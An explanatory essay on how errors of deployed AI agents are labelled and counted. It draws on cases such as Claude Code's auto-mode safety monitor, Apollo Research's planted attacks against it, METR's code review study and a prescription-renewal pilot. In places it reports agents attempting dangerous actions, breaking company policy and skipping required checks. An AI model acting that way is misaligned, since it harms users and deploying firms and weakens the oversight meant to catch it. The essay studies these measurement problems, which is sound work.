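# Who labels the ground truth when autonomous agents are graded in deployment

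## What it means to label an agent's decision

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code and close security alerts. To learn how often an agent errs, someone has to check what it did and record whether it was right. That record is a label, and whoever makes it is the labeller, which can be a person, an organisation or another model. Engineers often call the labels they score against "ground truth". The term is a little misleading for a deployed agent, because a labeller had to produce each label using particular evidence and a particular rule.

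Imagine an online shop with an agent that handles refund requests. The agent's developer, meaning whoever builds and maintains it, may be the shop's own engineers or a supplier. The agent makes 100,000 decisions a month, and 200 of them, or 0.2%, are wrong. Nobody knows this number, including the shop's managers and the developer, and no log file contains it.

Each label applies to one decision, such as a refund, a refusal or a handover to a human. A trace is the recorded sequence of requests, tool calls, results and messages behind that decision. For example, a customer writes that a pair of headphones has stopped working. The agent looks up the order, sees that it was delivered 33 days ago, refunds €80 and sends a friendly confirmation. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. A labeller who reads only the messages sees a satisfied customer and marks the decision correct. If the same labeller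 then opens the order record, they see that the refund was outside the return window and change the label to an error. If they then learn that the shop had extended the window over the holidays, they change the label back to correct.

The choice of unit affects the error rate too. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, grades whole episodes, each of which is the entire conversation in which an agent handles one customer request. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a live customer-service agent at Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. They look for the first wrong decision in each failed conversation, because everything after it happens in a situation a correct agent would never have reached. A conversation with four bad steps therefore counts as one failure for Im and gives Keeta one decision to start repairs from, but it would count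 as four errors if someone labelled every step. Counting is simple in the refund shop because each request ends in exactly one decision.

### Benchmarks store an answer, deployed services have none

Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers stored in advance. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, includes a sample test in which an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. The agent passes if it verified the customer's identity, the refund was no more than 100 and has been processed, and the ticket is marked as resolved. A model also grades the agent's empathy and clarity. The test's writer knew before the agent started what the shop's database should look like at the end.

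A stored answer is still a label that somebody wrote, and it can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The same model scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, until a researcher found faults such as a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The benchmark at least had an answer key that someone could inspect and correct, and the model scored 95% once the faults were fixed and it ran in a less restrictive software harness.

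The refund shop has no answer key for real requests, because nobody has worked out beforehand what the agent ought to do. Im notes that deployed services typically fill the gap with a model that reads the transcript and returns pass or fail, and finds that these verdicts often differ from the stored answer where both exist. Jiang and colleagues likewise assume that no verifier can certify a whole customer-service conversation as correct. In a table comparing methods, Anthropic lists "Lacks ground truth for grading" as a drawback of monitoring live systems, but credits the same method with "ground truth on how agents actually perform". Both entries are fair, because the shop's logs establish that the agent paid out €80 but rarely settle on their own whether it should have.

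*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three practitioner workshops and a review of 87 papers, conducted for NIST, the US standards institute. It lists missing ground-truth data among the barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended, since labels often come late after deployment, cost a lot or never come at all. For some decisions, no amount of spending on reviewers would reveal the truth. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that alters a user interface to raise engagement. The change is correct if it raises average engagement across the whole user population, but nobody observes that average, only noisy samples from it. Refund decisions are easier to label because a written policy exists and most of the facts are on record.

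Companies have numbers that look like labels but require no labelling, such as the share of conversations that end without a human stepping in. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) report that a new support agent at T-Tech raised this share from 63.3% to 80.8% in a randomised test. They warn that closing a conversation does not necessarily mean resolving it, so they also tracked repeat contacts and had professional assessors read samples. The assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the interactions they reviewed. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, they found critical errors in 0.7%. Most of the difference between these figures presumably comes from what counted as an error, and a company could truthfully publish either.

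So the shop must choose a procedure whose labels it will treat as the truth. It might give each sampled decision to two trained reviewers with the full order record, and have a senior colleague settle their disagreements. Such a procedure is called a reference standard, a term from medicine, where researchers judge a new test against the best available method of telling whether a patient has the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting such studies, reserves the name "gold standard" for an error-free reference standard. For agents, the standard has mostly been human judgment. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues of 306 practitioners, in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

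### The four outcomes of a check

Suppose the shop runs a checker over all 100,000 decisions, perhaps a model that reads each trace and marks suspected errors. A "positive" is a decision that the checker marks as an error. Each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is really an error and whether the checker marks it. The figures below assume the checker catches 80% of the real errors and wrongly marks 1% of the correct decisions.

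| | Decision is wrong | Decision is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker marks an error** | 160 true positives | 998 false positives | 1,158 |
| **Checker marks no error** | 40 false negatives | 98,802 true negatives | 98,842 |
| **Total** | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The checker's sensitivity is the share of true errors that it marks, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Its false positive rate is the share of correct decisions that it marks as errors, here 998 of 99,800, or 1%. (Medical papers usually give the complement, specificity, which would be 99%.) The agent's error prevalence is the share of all its decisions that are wrong, here 0.2%.

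This checker sounds respectable, yet only 160 of its 1,158 marks, about 14%, point to a real error. The 80% applies to a mere 200 decisions and the 1% applies to nearly all the rest. A shop that simply counted marks would get

measured rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

which comes to 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998, or 1.16%, almost six times the true rate. The measured rate also barely responds to the agent. If the developer halved the real errors to 100, the figure would slip from 1.16% to 1.08%, and a perfect agent would still score 1%. With a far worse agent, one that got 10% of its decisions wrong, about 90% of the same checker's marks would be real errors. A checker can therefore look trustworthy on a test set full of mistakes and produce mostly false alarms in live traffic.

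Careful human review of all 1,158 marks would remove the false positives. The shop would then report 160 errors, or 0.16%, which is too low because the 40 errors the checker missed never reach a reviewer. Jiang and colleagues describe their own live figure as a conservative lower bound. They divide confirmed failures by all conversations in the period, including those that were never closely inspected and those where the inspection was inconclusive. Finding the missing 40 errors requires looking at decisions the checker did not mark, and at two errors per thousand decisions, a small random sample will often contain none.

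The shop also cannot measure sensitivity once and rely on it from then on. Bossuyt and colleagues point out that the sensitivity and specificity of medical tests vary with the setting and the reference standard. The table's columns can be headed "wrong" and "correct" only because the example is invented. In a real shop, the headings would have to include "according to the reference standard", and that standard's mistakes would affect every figure.

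### Why the developer's own labels are not enough

The developer is the obvious labeller because it is well placed to find the cause of a failure. When a refund goes wrong, the fault may lie with the model, an ambiguous policy text, a tool that returned stale data, or the checker that flagged the refund. At Keeta, Jiang and colleagues separate these causes by replaying the failed case, where feasible, and varying the model, instructions and tools independently. They also know which version of the policy was in force. An outsider with only a transcript can't run these tests or check the policy version. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. That task is harder than grading refunds, but outside graders face a similar lack of access.

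The developer usually also chooses the cases, which can skew the error rate. Suppose 150 of the shop's 200 errors are refunds the policy forbade and 50 are refusals of refunds it allowed. Even an honest developer who relies on customer complaints will find at most the 50 refusals, since hardly anyone complains about receiving money they weren't owed, and will arrive at an error rate of 0.05%.

The developer also tends to write the rule. If the developer decides that an undeserved refund below €10 counts as goodwill, and 60 of the 200 errors are such refunds, the error rate drops to 0.14% without any change in the agent. The new rule may be sensible, but it also makes the developer's own product look better.

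A company can gain a lot from a low error rate. Jiang and colleagues were building an in-house model to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which then powered the service. By their own inspection procedure, on a fixed test set rather than live traffic, the in-house model's failure rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of training, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Switching completely cuts the cost of serving an order by 70.5%. As precautions, the team uses an external model as the judge and does not show it which version produced a conversation. A reviewer independent of the model's first analysis challenges each finding, and a person approves each release. These steps help prevent a model from grading its own work too favourably, but they do less to prevent a company from doing so, because the same organisation selected the cases, set the policy and picked the judge. One participant in NIST's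 workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common, and Rao and colleagues record no settled answer.

An outside labeller who has never heard of the shop's holiday extension will wrongly mark the headphone refund as an error. A labeller needs the developer's knowledge but must not benefit from the answer, and that is harder to arrange than either an internal review or an uninformed external one.

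### Firms that let automated evaluation decide

How much harm a bad label can do depends on what a firm lets it trigger. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on an August 2026 survey by the technology trade publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% said they already let certain changes go live on automated evaluation alone, with no human review, where the agent or change is low-risk. Another 24% said they were engineering their systems to permit this within a year. The combined share was 56%, down from 75% in July.

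Where a firm allows automated evaluation to be the sole gate, that evaluation has become the reference standard in practice, and no second labeller checks it. Experience so far gives some reason for caution. Of the August respondents whose organisations test before deployment, 61% reported at least one case in the previous 12 months of an agent or language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed customers. In July, VentureBeat (2026) had reported that only one in twenty of 157 enterprises fully trusted automated evaluation, although two-thirds were using it or preparing to use it as the sole gate. That two-thirds may include firms without agents, so it is not comparable with the 75% and the 56%. Counted over all 140 August respondents, the 56% would be 47%.

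There is also some reason to doubt the drop from July to August. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and 53% of August's respondents made the final decision on AI purchases, against 44% in July. Plumb points out that the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%, so the changed mix does not explain the whole decline. About 118 of the August respondents worked at organisations with agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Chance alone probably did not produce the 19-point fall, but a difference in who chose to answer could have. The 32% is easier to interpret because it describes present practice instead of intentions, but it represents the answers of about 38 people.

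## Who can do the labelling, and what each party can see

If an outside supplier developed the refund agent, at least seven parties could grade it: the supplier, the shop that deploys the agent, the customer who talks to it, anyone else harmed by a wrong decision, an expert hired to review cases, an outside evaluator and a regulator. They hold different records and have different stakes in the answer, so they would probably arrive at different error rates even if all were honest.

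Few companies publish enough about their labels for anyone to check this. Anthropic is an exception with auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code traditionally asks its user to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, a separate model approves or blocks the riskier actions instead. Anthropic has published how often that model misses a dangerous action and where the test cases came from.

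### The developer

A developer can collect real failures from its own staff, who use the agent daily and can explain what they wanted it to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes 52 dangerous actions that Claude attempted in employees' sessions, which either the employee denied or somebody flagged afterwards. Auto mode let through 17% of them, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 attempted data leaks that Anthropic had generated artificially. The artificial cases have cleaner labels, because whoever generates a leak knows that it is one. But the 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is more relevant because the agent really attempted those actions.

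Nine misses out of 52 would give 17%. A standard way to express the uncertainty in such a small sample is Wilson's interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (9/52), n is the number of cases (52) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 19.6% plus or minus 10.2 points, or roughly 9% to 30%. This range is approximate because Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since the published miss rate for the first stage of the check, 6.6%, is not a whole number of cases out of 52.

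The interval accounts for chance in which cases turned up, but not for how Anthropic found them. A person had to notice an action before it could enter the set. If an employee approved a destructive command by mistake and nobody traced the damage back to it, that command could not be among the 52. Nor could a dangerous action in a session without permission prompts, unless someone spotted it later. The 17% is therefore a miss rate for errors that Anthropic's employees noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage and compared designs on these same cases, which would tend to lower the measured miss rate.

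The false positive rate has a labelling problem too. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, and Anthropic counts these roughly 40 blocks as false alarms. It does not describe how it established that all 10,000 calls were harmless. If ten of them were dangerous and auto mode blocked eight of those, there would be only about 32 false alarms.

A developer can also label its customers' sessions if the customers agree to share them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. The company's safety pipeline had already flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model re-graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly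 requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

Within the flagged pool, and by the model's judgment, manual approval was associated with more serious harm. The comparison cannot show how often either mode causes harm, because nobody graded the sessions that the pipeline did not flag, a distortion known as verification bias. Even the ranking of the two modes depends on how the pipeline flags sessions. If each mode had produced 63 harmful sessions, all of them flagged, but the pipeline had flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, with no difference in harm. That could happen if, for example, a blocked command often triggers a flag. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic reports no comparison of the model's grades with human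 ones.

### The organisation that deploys the agent

The shop knows its returns policy, including the exceptions, and holds the order records. It also loses money on every undeserved refund, so it has a reason to look for errors that its supplier might overlook. But the manager who chose the agent may not be eager to find them.

A shop may never label anything, because its supplier's invoice already contains a count of successes. Some customer-service vendors charge for each request their agent resolves. Intercom's *Fin pricing* counts a conversation with the company's agent, Fin, as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second outcome an "assumed resolution" and charges for both. But if the customer never answers a clarifying question from Fin, the conversation counts as abandoned rather than resolved.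 According to Intercom's *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, the company also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

Zendesk, a competitor, adds a check under rules it introduced on 18 May 2026. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation. If the model judges that the agent satisfied the request, the resolution is labelled "verified" and counts towards what the shop pays for. Otherwise it is labelled "contained" and does not count.

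These rules would work badly as labels for the refund agent. Customers seldom report undeserved refunds, and a model that sees only the text of a pleasant conversation is unlikely to detect them. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may argue, give up or telephone the shop. A contributor to Intercom's forum raised the last possibility in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), noting that the correction for returning customers works only when they come back to the same thread.

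The shop is well placed to spot such mistakes, since its own staff answer the phone. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest, an Intercom business customer, complained that Fin could get credit for conversations in which a human colleague had stepped in. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told customers that a colleague's reply after Fin's answer would cancel the charge, and that the charge depends on whether the end user asked for further help. That may be a reasonable billing rule, but a shop that copied the vendor's count into its quality report would credit the agent with some of its staff's work.

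### The user

Users know best what they wanted, and Claude Code's users judge its actions as they work. Their approvals would be a convenient source of labels for correct actions. In its March post, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%.

A research vendor working for Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out how carefully people read permission prompts. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

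A user's approval carries little information as a label. Suppose one in every 1,000 real prompts is dangerous, and that users refuse 3% of all prompts and 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, they would approve 97,000, about 86 of them dangerous. That is 0.089% of approvals, compared with 0.1% of all prompts. Denials carry more information, since a user is about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an average one, but only about 14 of the 3,000 denials would concern a dangerous command. Users also refuse harmless actions, for instance because they have changed their minds.

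Real users might do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. They might also do worse, because real mistakes are often less obvious than the planted commands. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure, because even if users refused half of the dangerous commands, the other half would still be recorded as approved.

The overlap between the testers' decisions and auto mode's also affects how to interpret the 52 cases from March. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). The second group is small, but apparently the commands that were hard for the model to recognise were also hard for people. Anthropic built the March set from actions that people had noticed, so it probably over-represents actions that auto mode also finds easy to recognise. If so, the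 miss rate on real dangerous actions is more likely above 17% than below it.

Users may still be able to judge an agent. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This may be partly because plans are unsatisfactory more often than single commands, but users also have a reason to read a plan. A shop that wants labels from its customers should probably ask a few of them a specific question ("did you receive the amount you expected?") instead of interpreting what the rest did or didn't click.

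### People affected by the decision

A wrong decision may harm someone who never used the agent. That person often sees the consequence directly and has no obligation to the developer. Some online platforms invite such labels by letting people appeal the removal of a post. In most other settings, the affected person has no record of what happened and no way to report it.

Waymo's robotaxis, though not language-model agents, also make decisions for which no answer key exists, such as whether to stop for a school bus. The Austin Independent School District in Texas was unusual in having cameras on its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found 20 illegal passes since August 2025 when it reviewed its footage after a similar incident in Georgia, and its bus drivers had reported none of them.

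Three parties contribute to each of these labels, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Software on the bus sends in footage of suspected violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol discard clips they consider legal, and the district's police decide the remaining cases under the Texas Transportation Code. Police never see a violation that the software or the BusPatrol staff miss.

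Without the district's labels from the footage, the public would have had only Waymo's word that its software update worked. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now performed better than human drivers in these situations. The district then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January 2026, including one on 12 January, after a recall in December.

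Still, the district can't calculate an error rate, because its system collects suspected violations and nobody there knows how many times a Waymo car stopped correctly. The same gap prevents a comparison with human drivers. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports that 8,000 drivers illegally passed stopped buses in Austin between mid-August and 10 February. That is far more than Waymo's 24, but there are also many more human drivers. Checking Waymo's claim would require knowing how many times each group encountered a stopped bus. Waymo could presumably supply its own number from its vehicles' logs.

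The district and BusPatrol also have a financial reason to mark doubtful cases as violations, because each citation costs the vehicle's owner $300 and the camera programme's revenue covers its costs. This doesn't make the videos less convincing, and Waymo can inspect the evidence behind any citation it receives, but a developer might fairly ask for someone else to review the borderline cases.

### The hired expert

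Experts can catch errors that neither an automated test nor a user would recognise. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the difference between expert review and automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took agent-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. The benchmark marks a change as correct if it passes a stored set of tests. METR hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 of the agents' changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one.

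On average, the share of agent solutions that the maintainers would merge was about 35 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a test suite can also be too strict, because its writer may have checked for one particular solution. But in a small check of changes that had failed the tests, METR found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues.

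The maintainers' labels were also noisy. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged before the study, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every agent's score by 0.68, so a raw merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. This adjustment shrinks the average gap between the maintainer and test scores from 35 points to 24. The correction is sensible, but 47 changes is a small sample. By Wilson's method, the true acceptance rate for such changes could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate could be anywhere from 63% to 43%. METR notes that its own intervals omit this uncertainty.

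METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality, so that they gained nothing from accepting or rejecting a change. However, they had to work without the automated checks they would normally run, and they may have recognised some of the old changes written by humans.

Experts employed by the developer are in a more awkward position. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has been testing an AI system in Utah that renews existing prescriptions, with its own physicians reviewing each decision. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*,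 the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. After a second physician reviewed these cases, the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician found appropriate was 97%.

The 97% figure favors the AI because the reported second review could only turn objections into approvals. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91% that were initially approved and objected to one in twenty, another 4.5% of the recommendations would have been in dispute. Both physicians also judged the renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way of knowing. These are two good reasons to accept the American College of Physicians' argument that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

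### Outside evaluators and regulators

An outside evaluator can avoid some of these problems by bringing its own cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic but never gave the company access to a separate set. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the system. Because Apollo planted the attacks, it knew the right answers without relying on Anthropic's labels. But planted attacks are less realistic than real traffic, and Anthropic warns that the miss rate there is not the same 7%. An evaluator also will not think to plant every kind of mistake that an agent makes by accident, and one that hopes for further contracts has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

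Outsiders need the developer's records to grade real decisions. Even a regulator with the power to shut a system down may see only what the company sends. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report each month how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, what its in-house physicians observed and what users complained about. Doctronic must also send excerpts from a random sample of cases, with personal information removed, but it draws the sample and chooses the excerpts itself.

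About three months into the pilot, the state had received two such reports, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the risk in cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". These findings are somewhat reassuring, but Doctronic made almost every judgment in them.

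Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), on the grounds that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates as they came in. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Its slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, list third-party validation of the reported data among the state's improvements and give the early finding that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

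The independent evaluation matters more as the pilot goes on, because Doctronic will collect the fewest labels per decision when the AI has the most freedom. Under the draft agreement, physicians check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. From then on, they review only 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would reduce the number of labels sooner.

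An outside labeller of the refund agent could ask for better terms, most importantly the right to choose which cases to label. That requires a complete list of decisions from a source the supplier does not control. The payment provider's ledger lists every refund, and the shop's inbox shows requests that led to none. If a refund appears in the ledger but not in the agent's logs, the logs are incomplete. The labeller also needs the order record and the policy in force on the day. Removing names and addresses protects customers, but it could hide that one household has claimed five refunds for the same pair of headphones. Replacing each name and address with a consistent code might work better.

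Audit law does not yet guarantee any of this. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable AI models. The audits start in 2028 and the duty falls on those developers, so the refund shop would owe no audit for deploying an agent. A developer's audit also doesn't ensure that anyone labels its agents' decisions, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its safety procedures without deciding whether any refund was right. For now, a shop that wants outside labels has to write the access it needs into its contract with the supplier.

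### Combining the parties' labels

The table sets out what each party would bring to the refund shop.

| Party | Knows best | Can see | Stands to gain | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent works and why it failed | Full traces, model and tool versions | Sales, if the error rate is low | Errors that nobody noticed or reported |
| Deploying organisation | Its policy and exceptions | Orders, payments, repeat contacts | Fewer losses, but also lower staff costs | Errors outside its own records, or that its policy hides |
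| User | What they asked for | Their own conversation and its result | A quick or favourable outcome | Errors in their favour, and anything they approve without reading |
| Person affected | The harm they suffered | The consequence, rarely the cause | Redress | Harmless-looking errors, and all correct decisions |
| Hired expert | Professional standards | Whatever the evidence packet contains | A fee, and perhaps further work | Facts missing from the packet |
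| Outside evaluator | Test design, and other agents' failures | Its own test cases, plus the logs it receives | Reputation and repeat contracts | Local exceptions and cases left out of the logs |
| Regulator | The law | Reports, complaints, whatever it can demand | Public trust, and vindication if it approved the agent | Errors that neither the company nor the public reports |

If these parties voted on each decision, they would miss errors that only one of them could see. Suppose the agent pays out €80 against the policy. The customer is happy, the vendor's model reads a friendly conversation, and an expert without the order record sees nothing unusual. These three would outvote the one employee who checked the delivery date. Counting a decision as an error whenever anybody objects would catch more errors, but it could also count correct decisions as errors. That rule would have done well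 in Anthropic's experiment, where at least one of the tester and auto mode caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, but both caught the same command in only 137 cases. However, every command in that experiment was dangerous, so no objection could be a false alarm. In live traffic with two errors per thousand decisions, most objections might be false alarms.

A better rule is to pool the parties' evidence and let someone who gains nothing from the label decide it. In the refund shop, an outsider would draw cases at random from the ledger and the inbox. The supplier would provide the traces, and the shop would add the order records and the policy. Together these form the evidence packet, the material a labeller receives about one decision. Experts on a fixed fee would assign the labels. The supplier and the shop could challenge a label by producing a missing fact, such as the holiday extension,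 but could not change the label themselves.

The same experts would follow up complaints, denials and outside records such as the bus videos. The shop should repair the errors these leads reveal but count them separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the error rate. The leads can also expose mistakes in the experts' labels. If a customer's complaint proves that the agent made a mistake in a decision the experts had marked correct, their evidence packet probably lacked something, and other labels based on similar packets may be wrong too.

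## Defining a correct decision before anyone labels

Two experts with the same evidence packet can still give opposite labels if nobody has told them what counts as correct. One may check whether the shop owed the customer the money, while the other checks whether the agent opened the order before paying. To prevent this, the shop needs a written rule, and it should write that rule before it sees any labels, because afterwards everyone involved will know which wording produces the lower error rate.

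### Choosing the unit

Suppose the refund agent takes an average of four actions per request, such as looking up an order or sending a payment, so its 100,000 monthly requests involve 400,000 actions. The 200 requests that end in a wrong decision contain 300 wrong actions in total. In another 1,700 requests, the agent takes one wrong action, such as opening a different customer's order, but still reaches the right decision. Of the 200 wrong decisions, 60 are undeserved refunds below €10, and the rest each cost the shop or a customer at least €10.

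| What counts as one error | Errors | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong action | 2,000 | 400,000 actions | 0.50% |
| A request with at least one wrong action | 1,900 | 100,000 requests | 1.90% |
| A request with a wrong final decision | 200 | 100,000 requests | 0.20% |
| A request that costs someone at least €10 | 140 | 100,000 requests | 0.14% |

All four rates describe the same month of work, yet the highest is more than thirteen times the lowest. For the refund shop, the final decision on each request is probably the best main unit, because it determines who gets the money. Labels on single actions are more useful for finding faults, but their error rate can fall without the agent making fewer errors. If the agent started looking up every order twice, it would take 500,000 actions and its rate would drop from 0.5% to 0.4%. Counting harm emphasizes costly mistakes, but the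 same mistake would count for €80 headphones and not for a €9 cable.

Labels on single requests also miss errors that appear only across several requests. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. One type is the "Cumulative Sum Violation". For example, the shop's policy might cap goodwill refunds at €100 per household per month. Four refunds of €30 would each look fine, but together they exceed the cap. The shop should therefore also pick some households at random and have a labeller review each one's refunds for the month together.

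### Four questions behind one label

A woman orders headphones for €80 and lets her son handle returns on her account. At 10:00 she phones the shop to withdraw that permission, but the employee who answers does not update the account until 16:00. At 11:00 the son tells the agent that the headphones have stopped working and asks for a refund. The agent checks the order and the account, sees that the return window is open and that the account still lists the son's permission, and refunds €80 to his mother's card. The policy tells the agent to quote the amount before paying, but the agent quotes it afterwards.

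| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | Yes | The refund reached the card |
| Did it follow the policy? | No | It quoted the amount too late |
| Did the son have the authority to ask for this? | No | His mother had withdrawn it an hour earlier |
| Was the decision reasonable on the evidence then available? | Yes | Every record the agent could open showed a valid permission |

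The son would call the decision correct, but his mother would call it an error. The developer could fairly say that no change to the agent would have helped, because the six-hour delay was at fault. A labeller who can only write "correct" or "error" has to pick one of these answers, and nobody reading the label will know which.

Agents often break rules when they cannot see the fact that determines whether an action is allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 60 risky cases in which the user wanted the action and it looked appropriate, but a hidden fact made it a breach of company policy. The researchers judged all 600 of the study's traces by hand and found that models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Retraining the agent would do little here, because it would still lack the hidden fact.

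An agent can also complete the task correctly after skipping a required check, which researchers call a near miss. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested a baseline agent on simulated customer-service tasks. In the agent's successful runs, 25.4% of the calls that changed airline data and 47.6% of those that changed retail data lacked a required look-up. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports between 14.7% and 33.8%, depending on the model. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found a violation in only 1 of 152 successful airline runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another, but it counts runs instead of calls and checks a different list of rules. A "policy violation rate" therefore means little unless the report also gives the rules checked and the unit counted. The setting also matters. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents under attack, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation. In 26 of those, the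 user had requested the forbidden change, so the run could not pass on both task and policy.

A rule that counts every breach can make the serious ones hard to find. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked at runs with a perfect outcome score. In 128 of the 140 runs by a Claude model, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. A labeller who counted every breach would fail 91% of these runs over a formality.

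US federal agencies face the same problem when they review samples of their payments. *Transmittal of Appendix C to OMB Circular A-123* (Fairweather, 2021) classifies a payment of the right amount to the right recipient as "technically improper" if the agency broke a law or regulation in making it, but not if it broke only an internal procedure. The refund shop could similarly list the few checks it considers mandatory, such as confirming who is asking, and report breaches of those separately from wrong decisions. Minor lapses, such as quoting the amount a minute late, would not count as breaches.

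### Hindsight

A careless decision can turn out well. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds without opening the orders, and 980 of the customers happen to qualify. A labeller who looks only at the result finds 20 errors, while one who looks at the agent's conduct finds 1,000. The 2% error rate is accurate for these refunds, but it depends on the customers' honesty. If customers learn that the agent doesn't check orders, and 300 of the next 1,000 don't qualify, the rate rises to 30% even though the agent hasn't changed.

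A careful decision can also turn out badly. Fairweather describes an agency that runs every eligibility check it can and pays an applicant whose papers appear to be in order. The payment is still improper if income data that the agency could not access would have ruled the applicant out. Classifying it that way makes sense for an agency counting lost money, but it is a poor measure of whether the staff did their job well.

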